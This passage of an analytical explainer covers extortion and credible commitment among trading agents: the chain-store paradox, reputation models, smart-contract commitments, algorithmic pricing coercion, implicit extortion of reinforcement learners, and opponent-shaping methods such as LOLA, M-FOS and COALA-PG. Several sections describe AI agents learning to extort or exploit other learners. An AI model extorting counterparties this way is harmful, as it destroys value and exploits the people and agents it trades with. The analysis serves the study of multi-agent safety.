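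Lasting relationships between a purchaser and each seller can also deter false reports. Suppose a good relationship is worth V more to each side than a bad one. A seller that shirks can lose V, and so can a purchaser that refuses to pay for good work. Barron and Guo add that the relationship can also go bad if the purchaser gives in to a seller that has done no work, which gives the purchaser a reason to refuse. Together, these incentives can support work that costs the seller up to 3V, as long as the purchaser cares enough about future trade. For example, work that costs $4 requires a good relationship to be worth at least about $1.33 more to each side than a bad one.

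Weak relationships may not be enough. Barron and Guo point to a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, where workers in the 1980s threatened to file formal grievances to get away with absenteeism and drug use at work. Productivity fell so low that the plant eventually closed.

This creates a problem for markets that rely on agents being able to leave partners easily. Easy switching makes each relationship worth less, so the market has to depend more on reports while losing one of its defences against false reports. A purchaser might do better to keep twenty regular sellers than to choose from all 300 every day.

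Developers could also train agents to report truthfully even when lying would earn more. Barron and Guo show that sellers who strictly prefer to tell the truth, even about their own bad work, would not misuse reports. But a truthful seller in the example makes $1 per deal, while one that extorts makes $4.99. If users choose agents by their earnings, the truthful ones will lose customers unless the market checks the work.

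## Threats and credible commitment with many counterparties

Filing a false report costs a seller nothing, so a buyer has little reason to doubt the threat. Most punishments cost more. The seller that demands a $50 premium, for example, loses $20 each time it delays a delivery. If the buyer refuses to pay and the two will never trade again, the delay gains the seller nothing, so it would do better to ship on time. A buyer that works this out can safely ignore the threat.

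Paying costs the purchaser $50 and a late delivery costs it $80, so it should pay only if it thinks the chance of a delay is above 62.5 per cent. The seller has to raise that estimate even though everyone can see that a delay would cost the seller money.

### What one punishment can earn

Having other customers can make it worthwhile for the seller to carry out its threat. Suppose they hear about each refusal and what followed, and a delay makes each of them more likely to pay. The delay costs the seller $20, and the seller gains $50 for every extra customer who gives in, so the delay is worthwhile if it brings in more than 0.4 extra payments on average. If there is only one later customer, the chance of that customer paying must rise by more than 40 percentage points, but with 100 later customers, a rise of just over 0.4 points each is enough. The same calculation applies to a single customer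 that will trade with the seller on 100 more days.

A seller that punishes every refusal gains $50 from each customer who pays and loses $20 on each one who doesn't. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that threats are useless in a population of agents who never give in, but this seller makes money unless more than 71 per cent of its customers refuse.

A reputation for punishing refusals is worth most where switching is hard, because customers who hear about it may otherwise leave.

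### The chain-store paradox

The argument runs into trouble if everyone knows which customer is the last. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, described a chain with branches in 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market. The payoffs in each town are:

| What happens | Competitor | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
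| Competitor enters, chain accepts it | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it accepts the competitor and earns 2 instead of the 0 it would earn by fighting. The competitor expects this and enters. As in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the same reasoning then applies to every earlier town. All 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40. But a chain that fought the first three competitors, deterred the next fourteen and accepted the last three would earn 76.

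Selten called the gap between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning "disturbing" and thought explaining it would need a theory of limited rationality. Rosenthal proposed in 1981 that players should instead attach their own probabilities to every later move and work backwards. Fighting lowers the chain's payoff by 2, and each competitor it keeps out raises it by 3, so on this approach the chain should fight in the first town if it expects that to deter even one of the other nineteen.

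### A small chance that the seller is tough

Trockel (1986) calls the credibility of threats the crucial point in this debate and lists two more responses from 1982, one by Kreps and Wilson and one by Milgrom and Roberts. Kreps and Wilson kept the backward reasoning but dropped the assumption that everybody knows the chain's motives. *Chain store paradox*, a set of lecture slides, presents the idea as a small probability that the chain prefers to fight, perhaps because its costs differ or because it is "crazy".

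The late-delivering seller's payoffs, once rescaled, fit this model exactly. Suppose customers arrive one at a time, each deal with the seller once, and see how all earlier deals went. A tough seller always delays after a refusal, perhaps because its developer hard-coded the rule. An ordinary seller delays only if it expects to profit.

The last customer knows that an ordinary seller would ship on time, so it pays only if it thinks the seller is more than 62.5 per cent likely to be tough. Suppose the second-to-last customer thinks the chance of a tough seller is 50 per cent. If ordinary sellers always delayed at this point, a delay would reveal nothing, the last customer would still refuse, and the seller would waste the $20 that a delay costs. If they never delayed, a delay would prove that the seller was tough, so an ordinary seller could spend $20 on a delay and collect $50 from the last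 customer. Ordinary sellers therefore delay some of the time, at the rate that makes a delay raise the last customer's estimate to 62.5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a delay is then 0.5/0.625, or 80 per cent. Since this is above 62.5 per cent, the second-to-last customer pays.

It would pay whenever the chance of a tough seller was above 0.625 × 0.625, or 39 per cent. Each additional customer multiplies the threshold by 0.625 again:

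| Customers left, including this one | Chance of a tough seller above which this customer pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.008% |

If the seller has 300 customers and each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is tough, the first 291 pay. An ordinary seller collects $14,550 from them without delaying any deliveries, and only the last nine customers have a reason to test it. Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar conclusion by assuming that competitors may be unsure about a chain's options or motives.

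A tough seller is easier to imagine in software than in a human business, because a program can follow a rule that loses money until someone changes it. But the model takes the customers' 1 per cent estimate as given, and its results depend almost entirely on that estimate. It also assumes that customers reason correctly through hundreds of steps and that none of them has a reputation to protect.

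### A policy of refusal

A purchaser with many sellers can use the same logic against extortion. If one of its 300 sellers demands $50, paying saves the purchaser $30 that day but encourages the others to demand $50 too. Refusing is better if paying would attract more than 0.6 extra demands on average. Paying would reach that threshold by raising the chance that each of the other 299 sellers makes a demand by only about 0.2 percentage points.

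Kreps and Wilson's model gives a similar result with the roles reversed. Suppose the sellers take turns making one demand each, and would carry out their threats. As before, a seller makes no demand if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 71 per cent. If the sellers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the purchaser never pays anyone, the first 287 of them make no demand. In the model, a purchaser can therefore maintain a reputation for refusing as readily as a seller can maintain one for punishing. The advantage goes to whichever side deals with many counterparties that each face it only once. When both sides have many counterparties and long memories, which side has the advantage is much less clear.

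*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the American policy of refusing terrorists' ransom demands as an example of commitment. Announcing the policy makes it more believable, because the government would lose credibility if it then paid. According to the essay, the major Western powers all signed a G8 commitment not to pay, but only the United States and Britain have kept to it. The essay suggests that the other governments may care less about their international prestige, in which case the prospect of losing some was not enough to stop them from paying.

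Retaliation can also make a threat less attractive. In the essay's main example, Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If she is committed to pressing it when Bob refuses, the threat is worth making if the chance that he pays is above one third. But if Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she carries out her threat, his refusal would cost her $2,500 in total. The chance that he pays must then be above 71 per cent for the threat to be worth making.

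Targets that act together are harder to extort. *Factors of extortion scenarios* replaces a single target, Bob, with ten people who have $1,000 each. If they don't coordinate, a threatener can extort them one by one, as may happen with ransomware. If they all retaliate when any one of them is threatened, the threatener has less to gain from each person than from Bob but just as much to lose. A company that runs a hundred purchasing agents could likewise have them all stop buying from any seller that extorts one of them.

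### Stubborn threateners and early commitments

Refusal works by discouraging demands, so it fails against a stubborn seller, such as a fixed program that keeps making threats and carrying them out however much it loses. Suppose all 300 sellers would make a demand if the purchaser were known to pay, but only the stubborn ones would if the purchaser were known to refuse. Paying costs $15,000 in total. Refusing costs $80 for each stubborn seller, so refusing is cheaper as long as fewer than 62.5 per cent of sellers are stubborn.

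If the purchaser paid only the stubborn sellers, every seller would have a reason to become stubborn, or at least to look stubborn. To discourage demands, the purchaser therefore has to refuse even the sellers it knows will punish it, which costs an extra $30 each time.

The timing of commitments matters as well. Each cell below gives the seller's payoff first, in dollars:

| | Purchaser decides later | Purchaser has committed to refuse |
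|---|---|---|
| **Seller makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Seller has committed to punish refusal** | +50, −50 | −20, −80 |

If the seller's choice is already fixed, committing to refuse never helps the purchaser, and it costs the purchaser $30 if the seller has committed too. A refusal policy is therefore useful only if sellers see it before they make their own commitments. Likewise, a seller loses money by threatening a purchaser that is already bound to refuse. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early and visibly. If both do so before either has seen the other's commitment, they end up in the bottom-right cell.

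*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that an agent might choose to ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. This could protect it from threateners who anticipate the choice, but not from those who had committed earlier or who don't care.

### Readable code and binding contracts

Software can make commitments visible before anyone acts on them. Suppose two owners each submit a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the programs can read each other's code. If one owner submits a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, the other has a reason to submit the same program, and then both cooperate. Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither owner could gain by replacing only their own program.

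The extortion game has at least two program equilibria. In the first, the seller's program delays unless the purchaser's program will pay, and the purchaser's program pays when it reads this. A purchaser who switched to a program that never pays would lose $80 instead of $50. In the second, the purchaser's program never pays and the seller's program never makes threats. A seller who switched to making threats would lose $20. Readable code makes both the threat and the refusal credible, but it doesn't determine which prevails. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly finds no obvious solution for agents that can simulate each other perfectly.

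The essay also mentions an argument that the worse predictor may have the advantage, because the better predictor can verify the worse one's commitments. A sophisticated buyer could read a simple seller's fixed rule, see that it will never change, and pay, while the seller cannot tell what the buyer has committed to. Language-model agents are harder to predict than simple programs, because neither their instructions nor their weights (the numbers learned in training) fully show how they will behave, and their owners can change either.

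A smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out its terms automatically, can bind an agent even if nobody can interpret the agent's own code. In the running example, the seller could deposit $25 in a contract that keeps the money if the seller delivers on time to a customer who hasn't paid the premium. If the customer refuses to pay, the seller would delay, because delaying would cost it $20 and delivering on time would cost it $25. If the customer pays, the seller gets its deposit back. The seller can use the same contract terms with thousands of customers.

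The purchaser could protect itself by signing a contract that fines it more than $30 whenever it pays a premium. Giving in would then cost it more than the $80 it loses from a late delivery. This works only if the seller sees the contract before making its own deposit, so smart contracts let both sides commit faster but don't determine who commits first. The contracts also need a trustworthy record of when each delivery arrived and which payments were premiums, which may be hard to get for physical goods.

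### Threatening to pay someone else

A threat doesn't have to involve a punishment. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, show how an outsider can extract money from a player by promising a reward. Their main example is a game called Concord, in which the players' interests agree. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
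| **Bottom** | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

The row player always does better by choosing Bottom, and the column player by choosing Right, so both get 10. An outsider now makes the row player a binding offer: pay me 2, or I will give the column player 3 whenever it plays Left.

If the row player declines, Left becomes worth 7 or 11 to the column player, compared with 6 or 10 for Right. The column player then switches to Left, and the row player's payoff falls from 10 to 6. If the row player accepts, it pays the outsider 2 and keeps 8. It therefore accepts, and the outsider never has to pay the reward.

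The fee must be less than 4, the amount the row player would lose by declining, and the reward must be more than 2, or the column player won't switch. The scheme is extortion in the sense used here, because the outsider would not otherwise have paid anyone to change the game to the row player's disadvantage. Ramírez and colleagues call it non-coercive because it involves a reward.

The outsider also has the usual credibility problem. Once a target refuses, the outsider gains nothing by paying the reward, so it has to commit in advance to paying it. With a fee of 2 and a reward of 3, the scheme makes money only if more than 60 per cent of targets accept. With a fee of 3.9 and a reward of 2.1, about 35 per cent is enough, if targets still accept when accepting saves them only 0.1.

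In a stranger version of the scheme, the victim pays to avoid receiving money. The game is the same except that the column player now gets 6 at Top and Left and 4 at Top and Right, so it prefers Left whenever the row player chooses Top. The outsider demands 2 from the row player and threatens to give it 3 whenever it plays Top. If the row player declines, the reward makes Top its better choice, the column player responds with Left, and the row player gets 4 + 3 = 7. If it pays the fee, it gets 8. *Game Manipulators* (2023) gave an earlier example of a similar offer, with a fee of 3 and a threatened reward of 2.

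The column player could make this second threat itself, but that would be riskier. It would earn 12 instead of 10 if the row player paid, but only 3 if the row player refused, so the chance of payment would have to be above 78 per cent for the threat to be worthwhile.

Ramírez and colleagues find that 56.25 per cent of all games with two players and two actions are open to the first scheme and about 17 per cent to the second. These percentages weight every way of ranking the outcomes equally, so they don't measure how common such situations are in trade. A game is open to the first scheme if its only stable outcome is some player's favourite. The prisoner's dilemma is safe because its stable outcome is neither player's favourite, while games in which both players get their best outcome are the most exposed. Two firms that already work well together have the most to lose if a third party pays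 one of them to behave differently.

Their analysis covers only one extortioner and leaves the case of several for later work. In the first example, the row player still has just as much to lose after paying the fee, so a second and then a third outsider can make the same demand. Paying three fees of 2 costs 6, while letting the first outsider carry out its threat costs 4 and leaves later outsiders with nothing to threaten. A row player that expects three or more demands should therefore refuse the first. It might well expect that many on a public blockchain, where automated programs can search for profitable targets and issue threats.

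### Prices that react faster than rivals

Pricing software can act as a commitment even without a contract. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study two firms that sell competing products. One uses an algorithm that reacts quickly to its rival's price and that the firm seldom rewrites. The other changes its price less often and considers only its profit until the next change. In their numerical example, the equilibrium prices are:

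| The algorithmic firm's advantage | Its price | Rival's price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A lasting rule, but no extra speed | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Instant reactions, but no lasting rule | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 |

Either advantage alone raises prices slightly, but both together roughly double them. With both, the algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges exactly 2.15. If the rival picks any other price, the algorithm instantly switches to its own most profitable response. The rival's best alternative is to charge 1.14, which would earn it 0.76, the same as charging 2.15. The algorithmic firm earns 1.21, compared with 0.75 under ordinary competition and 1 if the two firms formed a cartel and both charged 2.

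The threat in this example needs little commitment, because undercutting is already the algorithmic firm's best response when its rival charges less. The commitment mainly stops the firm from cheating on its own offer. With the rival at 2.15, the firm could cut its price to 1.38 and earn about 1.44 until the rival reacted, but a rule it can't easily rewrite prevents this. This fits the earlier finding that the side of a two-sided market that changed its strategy slowly got the larger share.

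Brown and MacKay call the outcome coercive, but it isn't quite extortion in the sense used here. The algorithm punishes its rival only with a price that would be profitable anyway, and the rival ends up slightly better off than under ordinary competition. Customers are worse off, and in this example they do even worse than they would under a cartel. If the algorithm instead punishes by cutting its price to cost, the outcome is closer to extortion and the rival's price is higher still.

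More competitors weaken the effect. With ten slower rivals, prices are 18 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 93 and 115 per cent in the example with one rival. All these figures come from a working paper with simple assumed demand, and only one firm has the fast algorithm. Differences in speed do exist, since Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that five large online retailers updated prices at different regular intervals. (A rival can also end up charging more without recognising the threat, if it learns by trial and error.)

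### Does commitment spread?

Agents that can't back down often do well against those that can, so other users may copy them. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) studies what happens when such copying spreads, using a model in which two agents divide a sum of money. Obstinate agents demand the same share from everyone, while sophisticated agents adapt to what they expect from the other side.

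Suppose randomly paired agents bargain over $100. Obstinate agents always demand $80. Sophisticated agents split the money equally with each other and accept the $20 an obstinate agent leaves them. When two obstinate agents meet, their demands add up to $160 and neither gets anything. The two types earn the same on average when 60 per cent of the population is obstinate. At that point, 36 per cent of meetings end without a deal, and agents average $32 instead of the $50 they would each get if everyone split equally.

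Agents that demand even more can invade this mixture. One that demands $99 would average $39.60, so demands rise. If every obstinate agent demanded $99, the two types would earn the same only when 98 per cent of agents were obstinate, and the average payoff would be about $2.

A population in which everyone insists on half is hard to exploit, because a newcomer that demands more gets nothing. Ellingsen found that when the size of the sum being divided is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and the outcome is always an equal split. Commitment can therefore spread without leading to extortion, since an agent that refuses less than half protects itself without taking more than half.

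The result is less reassuring when agents are unsure how much there is to divide. If the sum is equally likely to be $60 or $140, two agents that each insist on $50 lose half their deals, while flexible agents could still agree. Ellingsen found that sophisticated agents survive if there is enough of this uncertainty. Ellingsen (1995), an earlier version of the paper, adds that flexibility encourages greed, so some bargaining ends in conflict. This case probably describes trading agents better, since they rarely know exactly what a deal is worth to the other side.

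Ellingsen's agents may also recognise each other's strategies, which strongly affects whether refusal spreads. If sellers can tell which purchasers never pay, they leave those purchasers alone, and other purchasers have a reason to copy them. Otherwise, sellers threaten everyone, and a purchaser that refuses loses $80 each time while one that pays loses $50, so selection works against refusal. Refusers would still benefit the whole market if there were enough of them to make extortion unprofitable, but no individual purchaser gains by refusing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good for much the same reason.

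A population of only sophisticated players may not last either. In Abreu and Gul's (2000) bargaining model, which Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) tested in the laboratory, the presence of some obstinate players gives everyone else a reason to pretend to be obstinate. Abreu and Sethi (2003) concluded that evolution would keep real obstinate players in such a population if being rational lowered a player's payoff even slightly. For example, players that always demand half get the same split as everyone else when they meet sophisticated agents, but without the loss from working out a strategy. For a language-model agent, that loss might be the computing time it spends analysing each counterparty.

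### When two obstinate agents meet

If a seller that always punishes refusal meets a purchaser that never pays, the seller loses $20 a day and the purchaser $80. After 200 days they have lost $20,000 between them. The purchaser's share is $16,000, and it would have lost only $10,000 by paying from the start, so refusing makes sense only if it discourages other sellers from making threats.

A conflict can also last a long time when both agents are only pretending. With 200 days left, refusing for one more day costs the purchaser $30 more than paying, but would save it nearly $10,000 if the seller gave up. The purchaser should therefore hold out if it thinks there is at least a 0.3 per cent chance that the seller will give up that day. The seller risks $20 for a chance at nearly $10,000, so it needs only a 0.2 per cent chance that the purchaser will give in. Each can reasonably keep waiting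 for the other, even though both would have been better off if the dispute had never begun.

An owner who checks the accounts every week could end the conflict after losing $560 as the purchaser or $140 as the seller. But a counterparty that knows the owner will step in has a reason to hold out for that week. An owner who wants their agent's threats or refusals to be fully believed has to give up the power to call them off, and if both owners do this, nobody can stop the losses.

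## Simulations of agents that learn while they trade

A threat works on a reasoning target only if the target believes it. An agent that learns from its own results can be extorted without believing or even receiving a threat, because it will find that refusing leads to worse outcomes. This makes such agents easy targets for implicit extortion.

### An attack after every refusal

In an example that alignment researchers discuss, a manipulator asks a target for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack whenever the target refuses. Each attack costs the manipulator $500 and the target $150. The target uses reinforcement learning, meaning it tries actions and repeats the ones that bring the most reward. Paying is $50 cheaper than refusing, so it learns to pay. It still has to refuse now and then in case conditions have changed. Suppose it refuses one demand in ten. Over ten demands, the manipulator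 collects $900 and spends $500 on one attack, for a profit of $400. The target loses $1,050.

Call the share of demands that the target refuses ε. Two ratios determine how high ε can go before the scheme loses money. Payment efficiency is what the manipulator gains from a payment divided by what the payment costs the target, which is 1 for cash. Destructive efficiency is the damage to the target divided by what it costs the manipulator to do that damage, here 150/500 = 0.3. The manipulator can make a profit if

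payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > ε.

To see why, suppose the manipulator spends $1 on each punishment and the target loses $0.30. The target will then pay up to $0.30 to avoid the punishment. The manipulator collects that sum when the target pays and spends $1 when it refuses, so it profits if 0.3 × (1 − ε) is more than ε. When ε is small, 1 − ε is close to 1, which gives the condition above. In the example, the exact limit is a refusal rate of 23 per cent, compared with 30 per cent under the approximation. If the manipulator demands only $100 when the target would have paid almost $150, the limit falls to about 17 per cent.

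A seller that spends $20 to do $80 of damage has a destructive efficiency of 4, so it can profit even from a purchaser that refuses more often than it pays.

Getting a target to start paying is the expensive part, because at first the target refuses nearly every demand. The manipulator can overcome this by starting with rewards. It might send back $20 for every $10 it receives, then cut the reward towards $10 once the target pays regularly, and punish refusals more as the reward shrinks. A reinforcement learner responds only to the difference in payoff between paying and refusing, and the punishments can keep that difference constant.

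### Why learners miss the cost of paying

Paying a manipulator is the best reply if the manipulator will never change, but it becomes a mistake when other manipulators notice. For example, a purchasing agent that pays one seller $50 a day might end up paying 300 sellers. To learn this from experience, the agent would have to connect a payment with demands that arrive months later. By then it has revised its behaviour many times and taken thousands of other actions, so ordinary reinforcement learning can't trace the demands back to the decision to pay.

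A better model of the world doesn't solve the problem. An agent that plans ahead can learn that refusals cause cyberattacks and still treat the attacks as a natural hazard, like rain, even though the attacker would stop if it gained nothing from them. This mistake is hard to spot when the manipulator hides its role. If it runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product, the company may conclude that its customers dislike change. An agent can't apply a policy of refusing extortioners if it doesn't know it is dealing with one.

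Implicit extortion could come from people, systems trained to imitate people, or learning agents whose overseers reward them for extorting others. This is a reply to the objection that carrying out implicit extortion takes long-term thinking too, so agents that can't see what they lose by giving in shouldn't be able to extort anyone either.

The alignment researcher who proposed the example doesn't expect implicit extortion to matter much in the long run. Every agent can do it, so it shouldn't give one kind of agent more influence than another, although it would waste resources. Critics replied that this might be wrong if the AI systems that people know how to make safe are bad at long-term planning and other systems are good at it. He conceded that influence could shift in this way and claimed only that the effect didn't seem large.

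In trade, the effects may also not cancel out because the late-delivering seller can do four dollars of damage for each dollar it spends, and its customers may have no comparable way to hurt it. Even between equals, where neither side gets ahead, each cyberattack in the example still destroys $650.

### Learning to shape another learner

Most learning algorithms treat the other player as part of a fixed environment. A naive learner of this kind repeatedly makes small changes to its strategy that would raise its payoff if the other player's strategy stayed the same. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) paired such learners 100,000 times in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, starting them from random strategies. About 6 per cent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others in mutual defection.

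Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what the other agent learns. It began with Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, whose algorithm is known as LOLA. A naive learner tries to raise

its payoff from (own strategy, other's strategy),

while a LOLA agent tries to raise

its payoff from (own strategy, other's strategy + other's next learning step).

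The other player's next learning step depends on the LOLA agent's strategy, so the LOLA agent can use its strategy to influence that step. If it returns cooperation and punishes defection, for example, the other player's next step will be towards cooperation. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA agents learn something close to tit-for-tat when they play each other.

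LOLA looks only a short way ahead, and its basic version needs access to the other agent's internal parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to share. It also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant".

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that shapes opponents over a much longer period. It treats a whole repeated game as one move in a larger game. In each of 100 rounds, M-FOS chooses a strategy, plays the repeated game and lets the opponent learn from the result. Its reward is the total from all these games, so it can take a loss early on if this makes the opponent more useful later. It doesn't need a model of how the opponent learns, although in the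 simplest games it is given the opponent's current strategy.

Lu and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs, after adding 2 to each, match the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. On this scale, M-FOS earned more than 1 against every rival method, including LOLA. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, naive learners earned less than 0 because they adjusted too slowly to find their best reply. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that M-FOS exploited this slowness by alternating between something like extortion and outright defection once a learner cooperated consistently.

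An opponent that adapts faster loses less to M-FOS. In one test, the opponent saw M-FOS's next strategy in advance and had time to find a nearly perfect reply. M-FOS still averaged 1.29. It always defected after its opponent defected, and usually, but not always, cooperated after its opponent cooperated. An extortioner with a factor of 3 would earn the same 1.29 against an opponent that always cooperates, and leave that opponent 0.43. So M-FOS, which nobody had programmed to extort, had probably learned to take about three times its opponent's surplus.

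M-FOS needs many practice runs, each against an opponent that starts afresh. A seller can't reset a real customer, but a company with thousands of similar customers could practise on some of them and use what it learned on the rest, or practise on simulated customers. A large market might therefore make this kind of extortion easier to learn.

Two M-FOS agents cooperate with each other, but this result relied on a careful training schedule. Each agent first trained only against naive learners, which Lu and colleagues gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents, because training the agents directly against each other was unstable and depended heavily on where they started. Rival companies are unlikely to coordinate their training in this way, so the Foundation's article seems too optimistic in concluding that a world full of M-FOS agents would be as cooperative as possible. The article also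 reports a more deliberate remedy. When M-FOS is rewarded for the average payoff of both players, it steers its partner into full cooperation.

### When two extortioners train against each other

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) worked out why agents that shape naive learners end up extorting them but can cooperate with each other. They call agents that take other players' learning into account "learning-aware". They first studied strategies that remember only the previous round, in the same donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where they could calculate the exact effect of every small change to a strategy.

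Learning-aware agents that trained against naive learners came to extort them, even when the learning-aware agents started out as unconditional defectors. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

Extortion can lead to cooperation between learning agents, even though two fixed extortioners earn nothing from each other. Suppose both have an extortion factor of 3, which here means returning cooperation five times in seven. Whenever one cooperates, it loses 1 and gets back an average of 1.43 in the next round, a net gain of 0.43. The other gains three times as much, but that doesn't affect an agent that compares only its own payoff before and after a change. Both therefore have a reason to cooperate more. When one does, for example by returning cooperation more reliably, the other's gain from cooperating also rises.

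The result therefore depends on agents learning from their own payoffs instead of copying whoever earns more.

In mixed groups, where each agent played both naive learners and other learning-aware agents, the agents learned to cooperate. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could observe the others learning and so none discovered that changing its own strategy would change how the others behaved. An agent that plays naive learners can see this effect and learns to extort them. Playing other extortioners then pushes it towards cooperation.

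The same reasoning explains LOLA's success. LOLA starts its prediction from the other agent's actual strategy, so with only a few steps of look-ahead it still responds to the real opponent, and two LOLA agents cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of steps, LOLA agents earned little from each other. Both were trying to extort the other, although the result looked like plain defection. The extortion showed when the researchers fixed the strategy of an agent trained with 20 steps of look-ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

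To test the idea without exact calculations, the researchers trained neural networks with their own method, COALA-PG. The networks weren't told whom they were playing and had to work it out from the moves. They extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. When the researchers trained the same kind of network with the M-FOS rule instead, the whole group ended up defecting, which is another reason to doubt that M-FOS agents would always cooperate.

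The pattern also appeared in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game that more closely resembles a real shared resource. Players earn rewards by picking apples, which grow faster when someone cleans a polluted river. They can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for a while. Agents trained with COALA-PG got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and zap less. The naive learners were exploited in that they did more than their share of the work, but they earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods. When two COALA-PG agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by other methods did.

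### Adapting within a single game

The naive learners in these experiments change their strategies between games. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can also become extortable by adapting within one game, without any change to their weights. Language models can adapt this way too, so the experiment is more relevant to current trading agents than most earlier work.

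Each game lasted 100 rounds and had the same payoffs as before. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against opponents with fixed, randomly chosen one-round strategies, with no information about which kind it faced. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, which they call predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict how a game will continue and picks actions by simulating the next 15 rounds.

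Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents. Weis and colleagues then changed the setup in two ways to see what the result depended on:

| What the agents trained with | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Mixed opponents, identities hidden | Cooperation |
| Mixed opponents, identities revealed | Mutual defection |
| Only another learning agent | Mutual defection |

In both failed versions, an agent has little need to work out its opponent's strategy during the game, so it doesn't learn to adapt. An opponent then gains nothing by trying to shape it.

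This result complicates the case for labels that identify an agent's vendor or model. In the evolutionary models, a label helped extortioners cooperate with their own kind, but here, telling agents that they faced another learner ended their cooperation.

Weis and colleagues checked this explanation one stage at a time. They first trained an agent only against the fixed random strategies, and it learned to find a good reply to each one within a game. Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation its best reply and then taking most of the benefit. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during a game, training reinforced the change, and the pair moved towards full cooperation.

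The new agent earned about 1.25 with A2C but about 0.9 with PPI, less than the 1 that each side gets from mutual cooperation. The A2C agent's play was irregular, so it may have found a weakness in that opponent instead of a general way to extort. In the last stage, some pairs of A2C agents began to cooperate but later returned to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

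The agents also didn't cooperate with everyone. Partway through training in the mixed pool, they defected heavily once they had identified an opponent with a fixed strategy that, unlike tit-for-tat, didn't punish defection. In a market, the equivalent might be a simple program that always pays on time, which these agents would exploit while dealing fairly with each other.

The experiment used small networks with only two actions to choose from, so it shows that mutual extortion can produce cooperation, but not that it will do so between language models. The agents also had equal power over each other, whereas a seller that can extort its customers has no reason to stop if the customers can't extort it in return.

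### Players who refuse to adapt

An agent that never adapts can't learn to give in to extortion. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the usual setup by keeping the target's strategy fixed and letting the extortioner learn. They found four classes of "unbending" strategies, which make harsher demands less profitable for the extortioner. One class includes every generous strategy.

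For the generous strategy with a factor of 3 from the earlier examples, where b = 3 and c = 1, Chen and Fu's formula gives these payoffs per round:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner | Generous player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extortion) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| No upper limit | 1.33 | 0 |

An extortioner that wants to earn more will therefore keep lowering its extortion factor until the split is equal. Chen and Fu also let the learner choose any strategy that reacts to the last move, with b = 4 and c = 1. Against a fixed unbending player from the class that includes generous strategies, the learner always ended up cooperating fully. Against some other unbending players, including those in the same class as the PSO Gambler, it could end in full cooperation or permanent defection, depending on its starting strategy.

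Win-stay, lose-shift, which did well in large populations, is unbending only in games where the two players earn less in total when one cooperates alone than when both defect. The donation game doesn't meet this condition. In the harsher games that do, the strategy even outscores extortioners.

As with the Gambler, an agent that holds out earns less in the meantime (0.5 per round instead of 0.8 against an extortion factor of 3), so a learner that follows its own payoff will give in unless the extortioner does first. Chen and Fu simulated both sides adapting at different speeds and found that the unbending player could enforce a fair split even when it learned quickly, as long as it kept some of its unbending features. A developer might get this effect by letting an agent learn prices and delivery times but fixing how it responds to unfair splits.

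Refusing extortion also worked when strategies spread by copying. In simulated populations of 100 agents with fixed strategies, extortioners almost disappeared under strong selection, while the Gambler, tit-for-tat and a generous strategy all did better than average.

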